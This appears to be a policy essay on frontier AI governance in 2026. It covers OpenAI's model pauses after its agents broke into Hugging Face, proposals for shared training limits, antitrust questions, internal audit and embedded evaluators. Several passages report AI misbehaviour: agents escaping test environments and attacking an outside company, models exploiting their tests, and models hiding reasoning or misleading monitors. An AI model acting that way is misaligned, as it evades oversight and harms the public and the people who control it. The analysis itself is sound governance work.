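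The decision of 7 August counts in OpenAI's favor. Astra had no part in the July incident, and the company slowed it because of the capabilities its own evaluations suggested. The framework required stronger safeguards at that level of capability, and OpenAI applied them to a valuable product. OpenAI had already tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top threshold for biology, and Anthropic did much the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

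The two-week pause is much harder to credit to internal review. It followed a break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. The company found this important gap only after something had gone wrong. The Next Web counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, though it noted that OpenAI had deliberately lowered safeguards for those tests.

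California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He counts it as one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

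OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. Similar incidents at other labs are a fair objection to the idea that OpenAI's culture is uniquely bad, but they don't rule out commercial pressure, because all the labs are competing with each other. In the statement CBS News quotes, he did not respond to the allegation about missed signs. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

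Publicity may also have affected what the labs disclosed. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the labs often reported incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If outsiders hear mainly about incidents that would have come out anyway, pauses will seem to follow publicity more closely than they do. A lab could also have dealt with a dangerous result quietly, and nobody outside would know that the check had worked.

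OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal check can override a commercial plan. The company gave up a scheduled release because of its own tests, before the public had used the model and with competitors close behind. The case is an imperfect test of whether commercial pressure weakens internal checks, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the fault. Business customers would have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions, and after a summer of incidents, another accident would have harmed the company more than usual.

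### Staff who fear that profit will prevail

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about their companies' unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

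Their technical concern was that the usual ways of controlling a model were becoming less reliable. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its tests instead of doing what its makers want. Some of the most advanced internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, this weakens both Anthropic's argument from August that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning should catch most schemes and the case for OpenAI's reliance on monitoring during training.

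*Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that "multiple" employees feared executives would choose profits over safety and felt that they were "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. These employees are well placed to know what the models do, but their view of the executives is a prediction, and the published accounts describe no case of managers overriding a safety decision for money. The employees are also anonymous, and "multiple" could mean a handful out of thousands. Still, their fear is notable because they had already watched their employers stop training and were not convinced that they would do it again when it cost more.

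An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic may delay or withhold models even if doing so hurts the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK notes that the report included no answer from executives to the specific charge that they would put profits first.

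Neither reply includes a commitment to stop training, which the most worried employees want. Anthropic's point about internal models is sound, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test. It also means a lab cannot address its employees' fears just by delaying a launch. Business Today reports that one option under discussion is to sell access to advanced models only through products for businesses, science and mathematics. That would bring in revenue and keep the full models away from the public, but the labs would continue training and using them.

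## Proposals for shared limits on training

OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and stopped training its most capable models in September. Its rivals could keep training, and OpenAI later said the September stop had hurt its competitive position. A limit that applied to every lab would remove most of that disadvantage. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and more than a thousand of the industry's employees have asked for limits of this kind. They differ over what to limit, and no lab has agreed to a binding figure.

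### Why a shared limit changes the incentives

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a well-known game, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two equal labs share a market worth 12 points. If they move at the same speed, each earns 6. If only one slows down, the faster lab earns 10 and the slower one 2. Each lab that races also adds a risk of disaster, which costs both labs an expected 2 points. The numbers are invented, but they give the game its usual shape:

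| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| Lab A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever lab B does, lab A scores 2 points more by racing than by slowing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 6 each if both slowed. If A then pauses alone, its score falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 8.

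Now suppose both labs accept a limit, with a fine for breaking it. Racing stops paying when

chance of getting caught × fine > 2

To deter violations, the fine has to exceed 4 points if inspectors catch half of them and 20 points if they catch one in ten. Twenty points is more than the whole market is worth, so a limit that nobody can check is little better than a pause by one lab alone.

Labs don't always need an agreement to slow down. If each racing lab added more than 4 points of expected harm instead of 2, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other lab did. The case for a binding limit is strongest when the danger to the public is large but the danger to the labs is too small to make them slow down on their own.

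In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause related work too. The developer that reports the failure would then fall less far behind its rivals, so it would have less reason to hide the failure. But the rivals would have a reason to dispute the result, since they would have to pause their own work because of it.

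### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down. The letter asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, according to the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

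Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The company gave up little, because the letter was not binding. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that it was time to pace frontier AI development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

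Amodei also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models could not yet deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers from them. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on labs using the time for that research.

The essay sets out three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

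Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the plan would do little to reduce dangers inside the labs, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

### Compute thresholds

Compute is the easiest thing to limit, because engineers can count it before a run begins. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for pretraining is

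training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10^25 operations.

That run would pass the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It would fall short of the 10^26 threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties but may continue training.

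A true ceiling on compute would be fairly easy to enforce at this scale. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about 29 days to reach 10^26, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But a fixed number loosens as engineers find ways to get more from the same chips:

effective compute after t years = actual compute × (yearly efficiency gain)^t

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^26 today. To hold capability steady over that period, legislators would have to cut a limit of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25. The threefold rate is an assumption, but Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration.

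### Pachocki's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. His measure is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text that its makers kept out of training. With natural logarithms (ln), it converts to perplexity as follows:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, but OpenAI does not give the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, the model's perplexity was e^0.99, or 2.69, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.69 equally likely tokens. In base 2, the perplexity would be 1.99, so any agreement would have to specify the base.

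| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 |
| Range where OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Lower scores mean stronger models, so the limit would be a floor. Labs would promise not to train models that score below it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki's example of such progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once the standard was met, the labs would set the next limit. He regards this as urgent because AI could produce a rush of new pretraining methods as early as 2027, and alignment research would struggle to keep up.

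Pachocki does not specify a first limit or a date. He expects surprises in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not propose stopping there. The condition that current monitors have "a successor" is also loose, because the labs would have to decide, for instance, what share of concealed schemes a new monitor must catch to count as one.

OpenAI published four caveats with the proposal. One is that labs use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's test set is its own code, which suits only its engineers. Microsoft could report a comparable score only because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

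The way a lab cuts text matters a great deal. Suppose a model scores 0.76 with tokens that average four bytes. If its makers used five-byte tokens and it predicted the text as a whole equally well, it would score 0.95 and look weaker than GPT-4. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Both versions of that model come out at 0.27. This fixes the problem of token length, but labs would still need a common set of test documents.

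Gains made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, are harder to limit because perplexity doesn't measure them. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's own graph, though almost three years separate them. A limit just below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its reasoning models. Pachocki would combine perplexity with "other measurements", which he does not specify. Perplexity is a more useful measure now than it would have been in 2024, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

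Perplexity also has an unknown lower bound, since no model can predict text perfectly. If the bound were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Small steps near the bound could therefore bring large jumps in ability, and whoever sets a limit would have to allow for that without knowing where the bound is.

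Finally, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Mowshowitz accepts that scores and abilities have improved together, but doubts that this proves one caused the other. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, though OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz still wants every lab to publish its scores, because they would show how fast each lab is progressing even if outsiders can't compare them between companies.

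### Capability thresholds and waiting periods

Amodei prefers to limit dangerous capabilities directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he outlines a law for frontier companies under which regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

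A limit based on a model's tested abilities comes closest to addressing the harm people fear, but it depends on tests that may become too easy for models or that models may recognise as tests. A regulator also can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the limit could stop a training run only after the model had gained some of the ability in question.

The same outline includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor with no human involvement. For 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

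OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A 90-day wait would be longer than that interval, and a 14-day wait would be about a fifth of it. The actual delay would be shorter than the wait, because staff could keep working with the older model. The law would also have to define "much more capable", and a lab in a hurry would prefer a lenient definition.

| Limit on | Main advantage | Main weakness | Figure |
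|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Engineers know it before the run | Loosens as efficiency improves | 10^25 and 10^26 in law, but only as triggers for duties |
| Log-perplexity | Reflects better pretraining methods as well as more chips | Misses gains after pretraining | None proposed |
| Dangerous capabilities | Closest to the harm itself | Tests can fail, and need a model to test | None proposed |
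| Use of new models in AI research | Gives people time to study each model | Outsiders can't see what staff use a model for | 60 to 90 days |

### Verification

Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity from outside, but they have to be inside the lab to check a perplexity score or a waiting period. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators with access to the models could compute the perplexity themselves on text the lab had never seen, which would prevent most of the tricks a lab might play with its own test set.

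Written reports are easier to game. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could satisfy any risk report requirement on paper while ignoring its purpose. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, but did not treat the framework as a replacement for government action.

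### Competition law

Even if labs could verify a limit, US law might forbid them to agree on one. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bars rivals from agreeing to reduce output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint promise to slow capability gains could violate the act, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Scripps News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that by 21 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google faced a lawsuit accusing them of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

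*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety.

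Kanter's point covers only part of what the labs want. In 2014, US authorities said that rivals could generally share technical information about cyber threats, which seems similar to sharing a test method or a warning about a model. But an agreement on when to train looks quite different, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether antitrust law would allow one.

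Lawyers disagree about how a court would view an agreement between labs to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have harmed their own case by talking about slowing down, because economists ask whether output falls, whatever the motive. He thinks the labs could have agreed on safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports both views. It also recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A shared safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any lab may exceed.

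In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that the mere risk of an investigation may deter cooperation that would clearly help. A limit set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, because each lab would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

### Labs that do not join, and China

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to Amodei's September essay without endorsing it. He argued that labs already have a strong reason to fix their models, since customers will not buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for faults customers notice, but much less well for harm to people who are not customers.

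A shared limit can help even if some labs don't join. It raises the risk only if enough customers move to a sufficiently careless competitor, as with a pause by a single lab. Each close rival that joins makes this less likely.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to China, because US officials also fear losing a strategic advantage. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's recent six-week delay in pretraining its next model equals 12% to 23% of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up all of it if Chinese labs kept their pace.

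His answer is to slow China as well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. If Chinese labs rely heavily on copying American models, they would also slow down when the Americans did, though nobody knows by how much. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is more comfortable than Amodei suggests. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a hotline for AI incidents, but it does not limit training.

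### Opposition in Washington

Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination need government support, but prominent figures close to the administration have attacked the idea. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

The administration is willing to hold back models in some cases. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. According to Fortune, the government made its decisions in that period with few rules and little transparency, so labs had no common limit to plan around. Legislation may have a better chance after January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress.

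### Whether a limit favours the leaders

Critics also suspect the labs' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules designed for firms with large legal teams let those firms write the rules and shut out everyone else.

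How far this is true depends on the type of limit. A fixed ceiling restricts the leader first. OpenAI has used a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, while Microsoft's recent model scored 0.819, so a limit of 0.75 would stop OpenAI almost immediately and let Microsoft catch up. But a rule that slowed every lab in proportion would preserve the ranking, and expensive licences would discourage newcomers. The leaders could also keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers Le Pogam's complaint, but they would face the full requirements just as they became serious competitors.

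### What the labs have agreed to

No frontier lab is known to have accepted a binding shared limit on training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to Pachocki's limit in OpenAI's post or TechCrunch's report on it. Microsoft later published its score and welcomed the transparency, but publishing a score does not oblige it to stop training at any point. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several labs signed in September, is voluntary.

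On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offered a starting point for shared standards. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei presents the six-week delay and the 14-day wait as experiments, which Anthropic can end at any time.

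## Internal audit, outside auditors and the law

A lab that sets its own limits usually also judges whether it has kept them. If a team at Anthropic ignored the company's 14-day wait, outsiders would probably hear of it only if Anthropic told them. As a partial remedy, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that each lab set up an internal audit unit, as banks and most large listed companies already do. Managers can put pressure on such a unit too, so other proposals and several laws add outside scrutiny.

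### The three lines

Schuett starts from the Three Lines Model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' framework for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and must manage its risks. The second line is specialists who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in this work and checks whether the other two lines do it properly. At OpenAI, the engineers who train a model belong to the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group does second-line work.

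Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. The internal audit unit reports to the board, usually to its audit committee, to keep managers from softening its findings.

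Schuett proposes that the auditors at a frontier lab examine its tests for dangerous capabilities. The lab may not have tested for some capability, or its results may not carry over to real use. The people who ran the tests may also have built the model and want to release it. The model may behave well only during tests.

Auditors would also check the lab's security, perhaps by hiring outsiders to attack its systems, and check whether staff follow the safety framework. A pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong reason to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. To find out whether these people treat the framework as a formality, auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read the documents.

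Schuett concedes that all this slows a company down. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's six months of tests on GPT-4 and might have added weeks or months of delay. He argues that such a delay can be in a lab's own interest, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors are most needed for faults that customers and investors would not notice, and a lab has less reason to wait for those to be fixed.

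He also admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He suggests that labs train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. He does not think these problems outweigh the benefits.

### A release that skipped its review

Suppose a lab's rules require a safety committee to approve every new model before customers can use it. An executive wants to launch a cheaper version of an existing model and tells colleagues that the lawyers have exempted it. The lab releases it without a review.

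An auditor could begin by comparing the models that the company's servers offer to customers with the approvals that the committee has signed. If a new model is on offer without a signed approval, she asks to see its exemption. If the head of the legal department has no record of granting one, the auditor has found a breach without testing the model.

An internal auditor who found no record of review for a released model would show the finding to the executive responsible, in case the auditor had missed a document. The head of internal audit would then take it to the board's audit committee, along with any evidence that managers had told the directors every release had been reviewed. The directors, unlike the auditor, could order a late review, withdraw the model or discipline someone.

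The auditor needs to compare complete lists, because if one of 50 releases skipped its review, a random check of ten would have only a 20% chance of including it. A yearly audit might also not find the breach until months after the launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes continuous auditing among the options. A program that compared the two lists every hour could raise an alarm on launch day.

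The comparison fails if the lab has no record of the release. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India through its own product, so an auditor at OpenAI would also have needed access to Microsoft's records. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Murati did something close to an auditor's work when she checked the supposed exemption with the head of legal. But she happened to be suspicious, and she had no standing duty to report her findings to the directors.

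### Auditing a process and auditing a model

The auditor in the example didn't need to understand the model, because she was checking whether people had followed a rule. Critics can object that no one can certify a model that nobody understands, and they are right if the certificate states that the model is safe.

Gomez and colleagues separate three levels of audit, and the objection has less force at each level below the first:

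| Level | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the classifiers stop a determined attacker? | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | High |
| System | Do the classifiers run on every channel? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the committee approve every release, and who can overrule it? | Slowest | Low |

Anthropic's missing filters on contractors' conversations were a fault at the system level, where ordinary IT skills are often enough.

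An audit of the process can still come back clean when the process doesn't work. OpenAI's staff had run every required test on the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found nothing wrong. A better auditor would have noticed that none of those tests measured sycophancy. Schuett mentions a related worry that a company may gain more from the appearance of an outside audit than from its substance. A lab could use a clean report on its paperwork to suggest that its model is safe.

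### Which labs have an audit unit

Working from public information, Schuett found that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit unit at the time. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that labs paid for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone checked governance as a whole or compliance with safety frameworks.

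OpenAI's public documents since then do not fill the gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, names no internal audit unit. It describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and mentions a chief compliance officer. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year. The company's legal department oversees the resulting updates, and material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

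No frontier lab is publicly known to have a unit that audits its safety framework and reports to the board, though one might exist unannounced. Anthropic has come closer in some ways, with its Alignment Stress-Testing team and the yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. Google's parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit department that answers to a board committee, but there appears to be no public information on whether the department examines Gemini's safety tests.

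Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require its companies to have an internal audit function. Even where companies have one, its staff have traditionally concentrated on finance.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have long had the kind of controls that Schuett wants, so their record is a reasonable source of evidence. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, covers just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010.

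They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combined several facts, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also took in how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. The authors then estimated, in simplified form,

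tail risk this year = a + b × index last year + other characteristics of the bank

Tail risk is the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days. The main estimate of b is negative, meaning banks with a higher index later had smaller losses on their worst days. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it.

This does not prove that strong risk officers made the banks safer, because a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. Using the previous year's index and comparing each bank with itself over time partly addresses this problem, but a new chief executive could still change the bank's attitude to risk and its risk department at the same time.

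The study is also weaker support for internal audit because chief risk officers and risk committees are not part of internal audit, the third line. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid is a closer match. It found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This supports the reporting line Schuett recommends, though the same doubt about cause applies. A share price also would not reflect the harm that a dangerous AI model does to people outside the company.

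### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors avoid pressure from a company's managers, but they can still face pressure from whoever pays them. Credit-rating agencies are a well-known example. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Those companies could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings a few years before Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to match, but only where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as on bonds likely to bring larger fees. In 2006 Moody's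 gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-graded securities, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Rating agencies could check their forecasts against defaults, but catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator who is too lenient with a frontier lab may never have their judgments tested this way.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors more independent. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted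 less. Labs have so far chosen their own evaluators, but they could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators work inside the lab and can follow a model through training. Most earlier outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

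Progress since then has been quick but uneven. Anthropic moved first with METR, OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, and the terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | Lab | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; may publish without Anthropic's approval |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Biological and chemical chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
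| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and monitoring | First phase limited to that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
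| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. The six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

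These terms give outside auditors much of the access they were said to lack. The labs did not offer them immediately. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The terms also exclude legally privileged documents, which could matter in a case like GPT-4 Turbo, where the dispute was over what the lawyers had advised.

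OpenAI's terms are tighter. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for Apollo's staff. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than that promise.

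The rule about conversations is the most serious restriction, because a skipped review may leave no document and an evaluator may learn of it only if somebody mentions it. The rule also gives OpenAI, the company under examination, a say in which rumours count as confirmed. That is a problem even if, as OpenAI could argue, rumours are poor evidence and an evaluator should have to confirm them.

Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. Those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*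 (2026) would narrow the job by having evaluators try to confirm or refute particular safety claims. That suits a small team, but if the lab writes the claims, the team may never look at problems the lab has overlooked.

Evaluators' financial ties to the labs are the other weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Yet it will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation fee, but it could also lose the joint business. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own funding, which would remove the fee, but the lab would still decide which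 evaluators get access.

### What the laws require

Both labs could end these arrangements, whatever they promised in public. Laws are harder to withdraw from, but most of those now in force require labs to publish and report information rather than submit to an audit.

| Measure | Whom it covers | From | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
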